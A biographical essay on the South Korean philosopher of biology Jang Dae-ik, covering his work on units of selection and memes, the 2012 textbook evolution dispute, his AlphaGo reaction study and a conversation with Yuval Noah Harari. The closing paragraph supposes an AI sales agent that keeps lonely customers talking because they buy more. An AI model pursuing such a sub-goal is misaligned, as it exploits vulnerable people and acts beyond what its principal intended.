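# Jang Dae-ik: his career from philosophy of science to Gachon University

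## From mechanical engineering to the philosophy of biology, 1994 to 2010

Jang Dae-ik (장대익, "Dayk Jang" in his English-language papers) is a South Korean philosopher of biology and scholar of evolution who also writes and lectures for a general audience. His degrees are in mechanical engineering and in the history and philosophy of science, and he came to artificial intelligence through the theory of evolution. His laboratory at Seoul National University ran experiments on how people reacted when AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. From 2020 he directed a centre for AI in education at the university, and he has since moved to Gachon University.

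### Species, primates and modules

Jang finished a degree in mechanical engineering in 1994 at KAIST, South Korea's national institute of science and technology. He then joined the graduate programme in the history and philosophy of science at Seoul National University, where he took a master's in 1997 and a doctorate in 2005. As a graduate student he worked in both philosophy of biology and the evolutionary sciences. In a research statement for his Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology, he recalls that people in the humanities criticised him as too science-oriented, that scientists wanted solid experimental results, and that he felt both pride and fear.

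Jang's master's thesis dealt with the ontological status of species, or what sort of thing a species is. According to essentialism, the older answer, nature is divided into kinds, and all members of a kind share some property that makes them what they are. Gold fits this view well because every gold atom has 79 protons, but species fit it badly, as Jang (2009) explains in *다윈 인문학과 인문학의 진화* ("Darwinian Humanities and the Evolution of Humanities"). Natural selection can only work if the members of a population differ from one another, so variation cannot be merely a deviation from some perfect type. The philosopher David Hull went further and argued that a species is an individual, a single thing with a history, and that organisms are its parts. On that view, no property belongs to all humans and only to humans the way 79 protons belong to gold.

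Jang draws a second consequence, about whether biology counts as a proper science. If a species of fruit fly is an individual, nobody should expect a law about it, any more than a law about one particular mountain. This makes the sceptics' complaint that biology has no laws much weaker.

A reviewer of the 2009 paper objected that essentialism is the mainstream position in analytic philosophy because of Saul Kripke's arguments. Jang replied that Kripke had used biological species as an example of natural kinds without considering evolution, and that essentialism rests on a physics-centred view of the world. This is a fair objection to the species example, but it doesn't apply to natural kinds such as gold, so it limits the scope of essentialism without refuting it.

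Between his master's and his doctorate, Jang was a visiting researcher at the London School of Economics' centre for the philosophy of science in 2001 and went to Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute in 2002. The 2009 paper cites a volume on the primate origins of human cognition edited by Tetsuro Matsuzawa of the Kyoto institute, including a chapter on sweet-potato washing, a habit that spread through a troop of Japanese monkeys. Jang uses the chapter to argue that animals faced with something new may avoid it at first and later imitate it, or even learn it with care.

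Primatology also gave him an explanation of why intelligence evolved. According to the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, the hard problems for a primate are social. Alliances shift, others deceive, and an animal that can read its companions does better. Jang gives the example of vervet monkeys, which can work out which of an aggressor's relatives to attack in revenge but are poor at remembering which bush a snake recently entered. He leaves open whether chimpanzees understand what others believe, as humans do.

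Jang's doctoral thesis is titled, in translation, *Genes, Selection and Mind from an Evo-Devo Perspective: A Modular Approach*. Evo-devo, or evolutionary developmental biology, studies how changes in the way organisms grow from egg to adult produce new forms. Jang defines a module as a device whose parts interact closely to perform some function but stay relatively independent of the parts of other modules. Evolutionary psychologists apply the idea to the mind. They argue that selection built many specialised mechanisms because our ancestors faced particular problems, such as finding food or a mate, and never "problems in general".

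Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby redesigned it and found that people reason best when the rule describes a social exchange and they must catch someone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. Cosmides and Tooby inferred a "cheater-detection module". Jang found this interpretation plausible but noted the objection that any adaptive problem contains smaller problems, which contain smaller ones still, so it is unclear where one module stops and the next begins. He thought the field had relied on modularity without discussing it enough, and he referred readers to the thesis for a general theory.

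In 2005 he also published a Korean translation of Edward O. Wilson's *Consilience* with the biologist Choe Jae-chun. In the book, Wilson argues for joining the sciences and the humanities.

### The unit of selection

Within evolutionary theory, Jang specialises mainly in the unit of selection, the thing that natural selection favours or removes. In the usual picture, this is the organism. For example, a faster deer escapes the wolf and leaves more young. But selection could in principle act above or below the organism. *Units and Levels of Selection* (2009), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists genes, cells, groups, colonies and species as candidates.

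The choice matters because of altruism. Biologists use the word without reference to motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* defines altruistic traits as those that lower an individual's fitness, roughly its success in leaving offspring, while raising another's. Some squirrels give alarm calls that warn their neighbours. Worker ants and bees go without offspring and serve a queen for life. If selection favours organisms that leave more young, such behaviour should disappear.

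Darwin's answer was that morality and altruism serve the group. Jang considers this a poor answer, for a reason that biologists came to accept. A single selfish member of an altruistic group receives help without giving any, so it leaves more offspring than its companions, and its descendants eventually take over. Group selection nevertheless remained the prevailing view into the 1960s, when, according to Tanaka (2008) in *The Evolution of Altruism and Selective Explanation*, the biologist George Williams refuted it. Jang attributes the decisive rebuttal of group selection to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), but regards Dawkins as a brilliant expositor of the British biologist William Hamilton's idea.

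Hamilton's insight, which he put into mathematical form in 1964, was that a gene has two routes into the next generation. One runs through the offspring of the animal that carries it, the other through the offspring of relatives that inherited the same gene. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b − c > 0

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness: the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of the gene from a common ancestor. (Jang's footnote gives r more loosely, as the chance that the two share a common ancestor, which any two sparrows do.)

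A full sibling had an even chance of inheriting any gene the helper received from a parent, so r is 1/2. If helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the sibling with three more, selection favours the act, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost. For a half-sibling, r is 1/4, so the same act yields only 0.75 and selection works against it. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, so the benefit would have to exceed eight offspring. Helping can therefore spread a gene even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction, which is why the view that genes are the real units of selection is called gene selectionism.

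Jang has critically reviewed the main rival theory, multilevel selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson (no relation to the author of *Consilience*) proposed it in place of the old theory of group selection. In multilevel selection, individuals compete within groups while groups also compete with one another. Sober and Wilson argue that altruism can evolve if altruists associate mostly with other altruists.

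In an invented example, two groups have ten members each, and every member would leave ten offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist gives up one offspring, and its help adds half an offspring to every member of its group, including itself.

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
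| Offspring per selfish member | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 104 of 132 (79%) | 20 of 108 (19%) | 124 of 240 (52%) |

Altruists decline as a share of each group but increase as a share of the two groups combined, because the group with more altruists grows faster. Sober and Wilson charge that gene selectionists look only at the last column and, by averaging fitness over all individuals regardless of group, hide the two opposed processes that produced the result.

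Jang reports the reply that the two models translate into each other. The invented case confirms this. An altruist lives, on average, in a group that is 68% altruist, and a selfish individual in one that is 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, measures how far altruists cluster together and can take the place of r. Each altruist provides five offspring's worth of help and gives up one of its own. Hamilton's rule then gives 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8, which matches the gap between 12.4 and 11.6, without referring to competition between groups.

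For Jang, the dispute is therefore about whether multilevel selection is one more way of looking at the process or the only true account of it. He published his own solution in 2005, in an article on altruism and the levels of selection in the Korean journal *과학철학* ("Philosophy of Science"). If the translation holds in general, counting offspring cannot settle the matter, and the remaining disagreement is about causes. Sober and Wilson have a point there, since the growth of group A is a real event that the average conceals. But that shows only that their description is informative, not that it is the only correct one. Tanaka notes that some philosophers and biologists have settled for pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) traces part of the trouble to four separate research questions that people often confuse.

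### From genes to memes

From August 2006 to August 2007 Jang was a researcher at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, which worked on the philosophy and science of the mind. Its director was Daniel Dennett, who was known for his writings on consciousness, free will and evolution. Dennett had refined a suggestion of Dawkins's about culture, and Jang later built on both men's work.

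The suggestion starts from the idea of a replicator, which is anything that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. The standard example is the gene. A group of animals may flourish or die out as a whole, but it does not leave copies of itself the way a gene does, which is one reason Dawkins put genes first. However, a replicator does not have to be made of DNA. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had already pointed out in 1970 that anything can evolve by selection if the items vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

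Dawkins proposed that culture meets the conditions for natural selection, and he called its replicators memes. A meme is a piece of culture, such as a tune, a skill or an idea, that spreads by imitation. People hum a tune in slightly different versions, some versions spread more than others, and those who pick one up hum something close to what they heard. The meme also gives the unit-of-selection problem a new candidate, because a meme can spread without helping its carriers' genes to spread. A vow of celibacy can pass from teacher to pupil for centuries although those who keep it have no children. Hamilton's rule cannot explain that unless the vow benefits relatives.

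Jang sorts evolutionary theories of culture into six families and finds that four of them understand culture largely in terms of genetic fitness. Memetics, the study of memes, is one of the two that do not. The other comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who denies that culture spreads by faithful copying. He argues that an idea passes through many independent chains of causes and changes on the way. This is a serious difficulty for memetics, because if people rebuild a tune from their own musical habits when they hear it, the likeness between versions owes little to copying, and selection has less to accumulate. Jang still sided with memetics, and in 2008 he published an outline of his "general replicator theory", which covers both genes and memes. It treats both as "intentional systems", Dennett's term for things whose behaviour one can predict by treating them as if they had goals.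 The date suggests that Jang took up this idea during his year at Tufts, though he could have read Dennett's books in Seoul, since they had long been in print.

Back in South Korea, Jang was a research professor at Seoul National University's centre for science and culture from September 2007 to February 2008. He then taught at Dongduk Women's University in Seoul until April 2010, first as a full-time lecturer and then as an assistant professor. While there, he published the 2009 paper, 200 years after Darwin's birth and 150 years after *On the Origin of Species*. In it, he argued that evolutionary theory should supplement the humanities and in places correct them.

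Artificial intelligence comes up only briefly in that paper, where Jang discusses reason and emotion. He rejects the idea that the mind is a perfect calculator, comparing such a mind to a supercomputer still working out the odds of a typhoon two minutes after it has flattened the city. He argues that selection favoured quick rules of thumb that are sometimes wrong. He also cites evidence that damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain that handles emotion, impairs rational judgement as well. Twenty years earlier, he remarks, hardly any AI researcher had thought emotion central to the field, but building "sociable robots", machines able to exchange emotions with people, had since become one of the main tasks of robotics. In May 2010, a year after the journal accepted the paper, he returned to Seoul National University as an assistant professor.

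## Books on evolution and the dispute over school textbooks

In 2008, the year he joined Dongduk Women's University, Jang published *Darwin's Table*, a book on evolutionary theory for general readers. He later completed a trilogy with *Darwin's Study* and *Darwin's Garden*. In the research statement of his Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology, Jang traces all three books to his work on the unit of selection.

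### A week of debates over dinner

*Darwin's Table* mixes fact and fiction. William Hamilton, who worked out when a gene for helping relatives can spread, really died after catching malaria on a research trip to the Congo. In Jang's story, leading evolutionists at his funeral at New College, Oxford, decide to spend a week debating evolution, and the BBC broadcasts their dinners live. Richard Dawkins leads one camp and the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould the other. The publisher counts 26 speakers, and the guests include Edward O. Wilson, Richard Lewontin, Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker.

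On the first day, the guests argue over how much of human behaviour is an adaptation, meaning a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped its bearers reproduce. Their test case is the biologist Randy Thornhill's much-disputed claim that rape is an adaptation. On the second day, they debate the unit of selection and whether selfish genes can explain Mother Teresa. On the fourth, Dawkins attacks "punctuated equilibrium", the theory Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed in 1972 that evolution happens in bursts instead of at a steady pace.

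The fifth day's question is whether evolution is progress, from bacteria up to Einstein. Gould thinks not, and he uses the example of a drunk who staggers out of a bar onto a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. Each step is as likely to take the man left as right, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter without aiming for it. Gould thinks the complexity of living things behaves the same way, because life began about as simple as it can be and could only become more complex.

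A made-up example shows how much this can explain. Sixteen lineages start at complexity 1. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up by one and half move down by one, except that those due to move down from level 1 stay there, because they can't go lower. After four rounds, six lineages are at level 1, four at level 2, four at level 3, one at level 4 and one at level 5. The maximum has risen from 1 to 5 and the average from 1 to about 2.2, although nothing favoured complexity. Level 1 is still the most crowded, much as bacteria still outnumber everything else. To find a real drive towards complexity, one would have to check whether more lineages rise than fall among those that start well above the minimum.

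In the book, Dawkins objects that the usual idea of progress is centred on humans and suggests that another idea need not be. In his own writings, he has proposed judging progress by how well a lineage fits its way of life, which can improve for a long time when predators and prey evolve against each other. His position and Gould's conflict less than the book's staged debate suggests, because Gould's argument about the drunkard's walk concerns only complexity, and a gazelle can get better at escaping cheetahs without becoming more complex.

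The week ends with public lectures. Dawkins calls religion a "mental virus", a meme that uses human minds to copy itself, and Gould explains why he considers Darwin's theory incomplete. A drawback of the format is that Jang attributes invented words to real people, though he lists his sources at the back. The publisher credits the book with raising the standard of Korean science writing. The newspaper Hankyoreh chose it as a book of the year for 2008, and it won the author's prize at the 2009 Korea Science and Technology Book Awards. In 2010 Jang received the Korea Science and Culture Award. Both awards came from the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, with which he was soon in dispute.

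### The textbook petitions of 2012

In December 2011 and March 2012, the Society for Textbook Revise petitioned the ministry to remove examples of evolution from school science textbooks. The petitions focused on the evolution of the horse and on Archaeopteryx, a feathered fossil animal that textbooks presented as an ancestor of birds. According to Scientific American's *South Korea Surrenders to Creationist Demands*, a reprint of a June 2012 report in the journal Nature, the society was also campaigning against passages on human evolution and the beaks of Darwin's finches.

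The ministry forwarded the petitions to the publishers without consulting experts. In *South Korea school textbooks drop evolution examples* (2012), Jung-yoon Choi reported for the Los Angeles Times that three of the seven main publishers had agreed to remove or revise the passages on the horse, and six had deleted or changed those on birds. The society's president, Lee Gwang-won, called evolution "an unconfirmed theory" and denied any tie to creationists, but a spokesman for the Korea Association for Creation Research told Nature that the society was an independent offshoot of his association.

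The petitioners based their case on a real debate among palaeontologists. Archaeopteryx is now one of many known feathered dinosaurs, and it may not be the ancestor of all birds. The debate is about the animal's place in the family tree and gives no reason to doubt evolution. The evolutionary psychologist Joonghwan Jeon told Nature that creationists typically exploit such debates to attack the teaching of evolution.

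Jang, who spoke to both news outlets, blamed the ministry for leaving the decision to the publishers and admitted that scientists had done little to oppose creationism. Some scientists thought the society's arguments too poor to deserve an answer (Jang called them "sophomoric"), and others feared that a public debate would make creationists look credible. He said the biggest problem was that only five to ten evolutionary scientists in the country taught the subject at universities.

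The surveys in the Nature report give his diagnosis some support. Almost a third of respondents in a 2009 poll did not believe in evolution, and of those, 41% cited a lack of scientific evidence and 39% cited religion. A study of trainee teachers found that religious belief did not strongly determine whether they accepted evolution. In the same study, 40% of biology teachers agreed that much of the scientific community doubts whether evolution occurs, a mistake that better teaching could correct. Religion still played a part. KAIST, where Jang had studied engineering, had hosted a creation science display on campus since 1993.

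Jang began organising a group of experts that included theologians who accept evolution. He recalls persuading academics to write a petition against the society's, and giving interviews to Nature and Science on behalf of Korea's evolutionary scientists. By July about fifty prominent scientists were preparing to submit a petition, according to *Encouraging news from South Korea* by the NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. A report by Science, quoted on Slashdot, names the Korean Association of Biological Sciences as the petition's organiser. Both accounts could be true if Jang recruited scientists for a petition that the association ran, in which case he shares the credit. The scientists wanted the publishers to update the old passages with recent research, as Gizmodo's *Korean scientists push to keep evolution in schools* notes.

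The government set up an eleven-member panel under the Korean Academy of Science and Technology, including five experts on evolution and fossils. On 5 September 2012 the panel concluded that all students must learn the theory of evolution and that Archaeopteryx must stay in the textbooks, according to Scientific American's *Science and Archaeopteryx Overcome Creationism in South Korea*. The panel accepted that the account of the horse was too simple and suggested revising it or using another example, such as whales. *Korean scientists counter creationists on textbook controversy* (Jeon Jong-hui, 2012) reports that the horse's ancestry has many branches and that the academy also wanted the books to stop calling Archaeopteryx the only animal between reptiles and birds. The petitioners had therefore found real flaws in the textbooks, and correcting them gave students a better account of evolution.

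The government backed the panel and asked publishers to make the changes before the new books reached schools in 2013. The society complained that the government had kept its members off the panel, and said it would continue its campaign. Most Korean journalists had deliberately avoided making an issue of the dispute, according to a KAIST study based on articles from eight news organisations and interviews with five reporters. The exception was the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, which picked up the story early and drew public attention to it.

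Jang later published an expanded edition of *Darwin's Table* with a long new opening for beginners, in which an avatar of Darwin explains natural selection, why evolution is an established fact and why creationism is not science. The edition also adds an essay on Gould, to balance the one on Dawkins, and an interview that Jang recorded with Edward O. Wilson at Harvard in November 2013, in which Wilson criticises Hamilton's theory of altruism.

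### From genes to artefacts

*Darwin's Study* came out before *Darwin's Garden* (2017), the last of the three books. According to the publisher, *Darwin's Garden* turns ideas scattered through the other two into Jang's own theory. This is the general replicator theory, which he had outlined in 2008.

The theory starts with genes. Humans, like all animals, are what Dawkins calls "survival machines" for genes, bodies that exist because earlier bodies like them passed on their genes. That explains what people have in common with other animals, but not why only humans built a civilisation. Jang attributes this to imitation. Citing findings from primatology and neuroscience, he argues that our ancestors evolved, over a long period, an ability to copy one another with unusual precision. Knowledge and skills could then pass from person to person without genetic change.

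Once people copy accurately, the things they copy become replicators too, so humans are survival machines for memes as well as genes. Jang considers earlier replicator theory too limited and wants to add "memetic fitness", or how well a piece of culture spreads, to genetic fitness.

The two can conflict. Suppose 100 people believe in small families and raise one child each, while 100 others raise two each. If all the children think as their parents did, the belief falls in one generation from half the population to a third, or 100 of 300 people. But if a quarter of the other group's 200 children pick up the belief from friends or television, 150 of the 300 hold it and its share stays at half. If more than a quarter do, the belief spreads, even though the people who hold it have half as many children as everyone else.

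Jang then extends the theory to artefacts. Bicycles have no offspring, but people copy some bicycle designs more often than others, so bicycles can evolve much as tunes do. In the next chapter, he asks whether there is any boundary between humans and nonhumans. He discusses Dennett's "intentional systems" and actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts objects as participants in social life. No chapter is about AI, but this one comes close, since Dennett's standard example of an intentional system was a chess-playing computer.

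The main objection to the theory comes from Dan Sperber, who argues that people rebuild ideas instead of copying them. If he is right, memes have no fitness in Jang's sense, because what spreads depends more on the habits of human minds than on the success of earlier copies.

Dawkins answered this kind of objection with origami. If each child in a line copies the previous child's drawing of a paper boat, the boat soon becomes unrecognisable. But a child who learns to fold a boat learns instructions, such as folding the corners to the centre. If one child folds badly, the next can still see what the fold was meant to be and does it properly. Sperber took this as support for his own view, since a learner who works out what was meant is rebuilding the idea.

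Jang's evidence about imitation applies better to skills like folding, where a learner can watch every movement, than to beliefs, which nobody can watch. He writes in his laboratory's research statement that he was still examining the recent controversies over memes, and he planned experiments with psychologists and brain scientists on the social environments in which ideas are selected. Those experiments would address the right question, because Sperber's objection is largely about what happens in people's heads when they pass something on.

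In the second half of *Darwin's Garden*, Jang applies evolutionary theory to subjects that usually belong to the humanities and social sciences, including religion, morality and sex. One chapter draws lessons for business innovation from evo-devo, the subject of his doctoral thesis. He also argues that science can become a discipline of values as well as facts. One of his examples is brain-imaging research which found that emotion and intuition matter as much as reason when people make moral judgements. This finding counts against psychologists who thought moral judgement depended on reason alone, but it doesn't establish which judgements are right. For that, Jang would also need to explain why a fact about human nature should settle what people ought to do.

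The book's chapter on social life includes the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate, based on the size of the human neocortex, that people live in groups of about 150. It also covers the hypothesis that the whites of human eyes evolved because they make it easy to see where someone is looking, which helps people cooperate. Jang wrote a separate book on human sociality, *UltraSocial*, which draws on several disciplines.

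Jang also translated the first edition of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* into Korean. The translation appeared in July 2019 as the first volume of a series called "Finally Darwin", according to the publisher of Choe Jae-chun's *Darwinian Intelligence* (2012), another book in the series. Choe, who had translated *Consilience* with Jang, founded the group of scholars behind the project. The choice of edition matters because Darwin kept revising the book. He wrote of descent with modification and did not use the word "evolution" until the sixth edition.

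### Too much empathy

In *Radius of Empathy* (2022), Jang turned from the evolution of social life to Korean politics. He argues that South Koreans have too much empathy and direct it toward their own side, whereas the usual complaint about a divided country is that people lack empathy for one another.

His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of empathy. Emotional empathy means feeling what another person feels. It works best for people in the same position as oneself, so the more strongly someone feels for one group, the easier it becomes to hate whoever seems to threaten it. Cognitive empathy means working out how things look from another person's position, which one can do for a stranger or an opponent without sharing their feelings. Jang describes emotional empathy as a force that pulls inwards and cognitive empathy as one that pushes outwards. The "radius" in the title is how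 far a person's empathy reaches. He wants to extend it through cognitive empathy, which he regards as an attitude that people can learn and institutions can encourage, partly through more contact with outsiders.

This explains why appeals for more compassion can make a conflict worse, if each side responds by feeling more for its own victims. The case for cognitive empathy is weaker, because understanding others also helps in outwitting them, as the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis implies. A swindler needs to know how things look to the victim. Cognitive empathy therefore has to come with some concern for the other person, and that concern may depend on feeling.

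On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. The publisher of the 2025 revised edition describes the episode as the extreme result of favouring one's own group and hating the other. This seems to attribute too much to empathy, because Yoon and many of his supporters also believed conspiracy theories about election fraud. A false belief about how officials counted votes is a failure to weigh evidence, even if feelings help sustain it.

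The new edition adds two parts, on education and on politics. In the part on education, Jang criticises parents who put their own child above everyone else's. He argues that parents who shield their children from every discomfort deprive them of the chance to learn how others see things. He points out that humans evolved as cooperative breeders, with grandmothers, siblings, aunts and neighbours helping to raise a child. He also accepts evidence that parents have limited influence over how their children turn out. This is consistent with his criticism of overprotective parents only if the damage comes mainly from keeping children away from other people, and Jang does recommend sport and plenty of time with others. He wants universities to stop chasing rankings and to produce young people who take on real problems, fail and try again.

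In the part on politics, he borrows from Amy Edmondson, an organisational psychologist at Harvard Business School who compared heart surgery teams across the United States. The crucial difference between teams that learned new techniques quickly and teams that kept failing with them was whether members could point out mistakes without being blamed. Jang wants similar safety in politics. The first edition already had a chapter on algorithms, though none on AI as such, and in its account of the martial law crisis the publisher blames YouTube channels for spreading false news. But Jang's advice is mostly for politicians. He asks them to accept court rulings whichever side they favour, and to respond to the suffering of the opposing camp as well as their own. He also calls politicians the most powerful source of division in the country, so those who gain from division seem unlikely to follow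 his advice unless voters make them.

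## AI research at Seoul National University, the move to Gachon and public lectures

From May 2010 Jang taught at Seoul National University's College of Liberal Studies, where undergraduates can design their own majors. He became an associate professor in March 2013 and a full professor in March 2019. He also taught in the graduate programme in history and philosophy of science, where he had trained, and from 2012 in the graduate programme in cognitive science, which draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy, brain research and computer science to study the mind.

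In the research statement of his Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology, Jang calls the appointment the turning point of his academic life. He had given up hope of truly combining philosophy and science after both sides criticised him as a graduate student. The college guaranteed its professors complete freedom in their research, which Jang used to build a laboratory. He recruited graduate students from both programmes and undergraduates who had designed majors in evolution or cognitive science.

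He came to call the group's approach "nature studies". He thinks no single field can settle an important question, and the best answers need both experiments and philosophy. His example is the question of what makes humans unique. Experiments can show that children copy a demonstration more exactly than chimpanzees do. But deciding whether exact copying explains cities and laws, or is one difference among many, requires a theory of how such findings fit together.

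Much of the laboratory's work was about social life. One study, published in PLOS ONE, examined how the density of people's social networks affects the way they draw inferences. Density is the share of pairs among a person's acquaintances who know each other. Another paper was about happiness and spending on experiences. Around the inter-Korean summits of 2018, Jang began studying how people extend empathy to an opposing group, the subject he later took up in *Radius of Empathy*. He also helped plan and run a government-funded centre on culture and the brain, which brought together ten professors in fields ranging from the humanities to medicine.

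### How people reacted to AlphaGo

Jang considers another project the laboratory's most significant work on social life. It took two and a half years and began with the Go match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, in which AlphaGo won four of the five games. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to check every one, and many experts had expected human champions to stay ahead for another decade. Go is also a mark of cultivation in East Asia. Chinese scholars traditionally counted it among their four arts, with music, calligraphy and painting.

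The laboratory explained people's reactions with social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. In one of Tajfel's experiments, schoolboys believed that the researchers had grouped them by their taste in paintings. They then divided money between other, anonymous boys and could gain nothing themselves. They favoured their own group and often preferred a bigger lead over the other group to a bigger sum for their own.

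When a group loses a comparison, its members can try to win the next one, sometimes leave for a better group, or change what they compare. The French psychologist Gérard Lemaine saw the last of these at a children's camp, where two groups competed to build the best hut and one had poorer materials. That group made a garden around its hut and insisted that the garden should count. Tajfel and Turner called this social creativity, in which a group restores its standing by valuing a different trait from the one on which it lost. It is the obvious response to AlphaGo, because people can't leave the human group and no amount of practice will let a human player catch up.

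In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) tested whether people respond this way. Young-Jae Cha was the first of the paper's seven authors and Jang was the last, a position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. A preliminary study found that Lee's loss threatened rationality and refinement, two traits people associate with humanity.

In the next three studies, the researchers had some participants think about how humans compare with machines, and compared their answers with a control group's. In Study 1, these participants were more inclined to rate other traits, such as emotional responsiveness, as uniquely human. In Studies 2 and 3, they were more inclined to rate humans as superior to machines on such traits. In Study 4, on the reason for this shift, the more people felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened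 traits, the more they valued the alternative ones as part of being human.

Social creativity requires the children at the camp to think that having a garden matters in the contest between huts, not just that only they have one and that it is very good. Studies 1 to 3 show that people claim the alternative traits for humans, and Study 4 shows that they also give those traits more weight.

The traits match a distinction drawn in 2006 by the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued that people use the word "human" in two senses. The first refers to traits that distinguish humans from animals, which include rationality and refinement, and the second to traits that distinguish them from machines, which include emotional responsiveness and warmth. AlphaGo therefore beat humans at something they had long used to set themselves above animals, and people fell back on the traits that set them apart from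 machines.

This also suggests a simpler explanation for Studies 1 to 3. If people already think of machines as cold, any reminder of machines could make them think of human warmth, even if they didn't feel threatened. Study 4 counts against that explanation, because a mere reminder should affect people about equally, however much they feel humans have lost. But Study 4 doesn't rule out the possibility that people who are generally uneasy about machines both feel that loss more strongly and care more about emotion.

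The main finding has some independent support. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on Go or on South Korea's attachment to Lee.

Given these findings, how strongly people believe that machines lack emotional responsiveness is poor evidence that the belief is true, because they would have a self-serving motive to hold it either way. The research doesn't settle whether it is true.

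Emotional responsiveness may also distinguish humans from AI only temporarily. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to questions that patients had posted online, and rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic. Writing such an answer takes something like cognitive empathy but doesn't require feeling anything. If Cha and her colleagues are right, people who learn of such results should care less about whether a reply sounds kind and more about whether anyone behind it feels kindness. Researchers could test that prediction with the same design.

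### Education, a company and Gachon

Jang's next posts brought him closer to AI. He was president of the Korean Society for Cognitive Science in 2019, and he directed Seoul National University's Institute for Cognitive Science from March 2019 to August 2020. Computer scientists have been part of cognitive science from the start, because many of its founders thought of the mind as a kind of information processor. In June 2020 he became director of an interdisciplinary university research centre for AI in education. Five months later, he became chief executive of Transverse, a faculty start-up (a company that a professor sets up while employed at a university).

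Like any chief executive, Jang had an interest in his company's success. It is unclear what Transverse sells, and therefore whether he stood to gain from schools and universities buying AI products. If he did, his advice on AI in education would call for caution. This concern does not apply to the AlphaGo study, which appeared before the company existed.

By about 2022 Jang had moved to Gachon University in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. The date comes from the second edition of Choe's *Darwinian Intelligence*, which came out ten years after the 2012 original. The publisher's text for that edition describes Jang as a distinguished professor at Gachon's College of Entrepreneurship. By 2025 he was "Dean and Chair Professor of the Startup College", and he was still dean in January 2026. The different English names for the college and the professorship are probably translations of the same Korean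 titles. His reasons for leaving Seoul National University are less certain, but the new job suited a professor who had recently started a company.

The college teaches students to found businesses. Its main programme, the Entrepreneurship Semester, is full-time and worth 18 credits. Students take eight courses, start a business in a team and get coaching from people in industry. In November 2025 Gachon agreed to admit students from Jeju University to the programme, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Gachon University Signs Agreement with Jeju University for Entrepreneurship Education*. Jang said he wanted to build a national network in which students could learn in Seongnam, find investors in Seoul and launch their companies in Jeju.

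In its teaching, the college mostly treats AI as a tool for building things. The Asia Business Daily's *Gachon University Partners with Kakao Impact to Foster Talent* describes a course that the college and the charitable foundation of the South Korean internet company Kakao planned for the second semester of 2025. Students work in teams of six to develop AI-based solutions to social problems. KAIST had already run the course in 2023 and 2024. Jang said he hoped it would help students become leaders who create social value.

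The emphasis on AI extends well beyond Jang's college. *At 94, Korea's oldest university president is still planning for future* (Jung, 2026) reports that Gachon's president, Lee Gil-ya, is expanding AI education across more than 60 majors. Lee also thinks young people should challenge themselves and fail. Jang asked universities for much the same in the 2025 edition of *Radius of Empathy*.

### Who sets the goals

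Jang moderated a conversation with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and used some of his questions to argue for his own view of AI. Harari had returned to South Korea after eight years to present his book *Nexus*. Korean Air's magazine, Morning Calm, published the conversation as *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* in its May/June 2025 issue.

Harari's main claim was that AI is an agent and not a tool. He said that people had fully controlled everything they made before it, from stone tools to the atomic bomb, whereas AI can make decisions and invent things by itself. When Jang asked where he would draw the line, Harari gave the example of an espresso machine. A machine that makes coffee when someone presses a button is merely automatic. It would be AI if it learned its owner's habits and had a cup ready before anyone touched the button, and the next day offered a new drink it had invented.

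Jang wasn't convinced that this amounts to autonomy, since people can still turn down the coffee. He argued that AI may find the best means to a goal but isn't yet setting the goal itself, a threshold "humans must never cede to AI".

Harari replied that recommendations are powerful in themselves, since people in Seoul used to learn their way around the city and now follow an app with little thought. That is true, but it doesn't answer Jang, because the driver still chooses the destination. Later in the conversation Harari gave a better example, saying that social media algorithms hold users' attention by triggering anger, greed or fear. Nobody opens an app to get angry, but people still set the algorithm's goal, because a company chose to maximise attention. Those people were not the users, so Jang's principle needs to specify which humans should be in charge.

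It also needs to specify which goals. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to increase sales. The agent has to choose smaller goals to get there, and it might settle on keeping lonely customers talking because they buy more. The owner set the overall goal but never considered the harmful one. Keeping control of final goals is therefore not enough, but requiring humans to choose every intermediate goal would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

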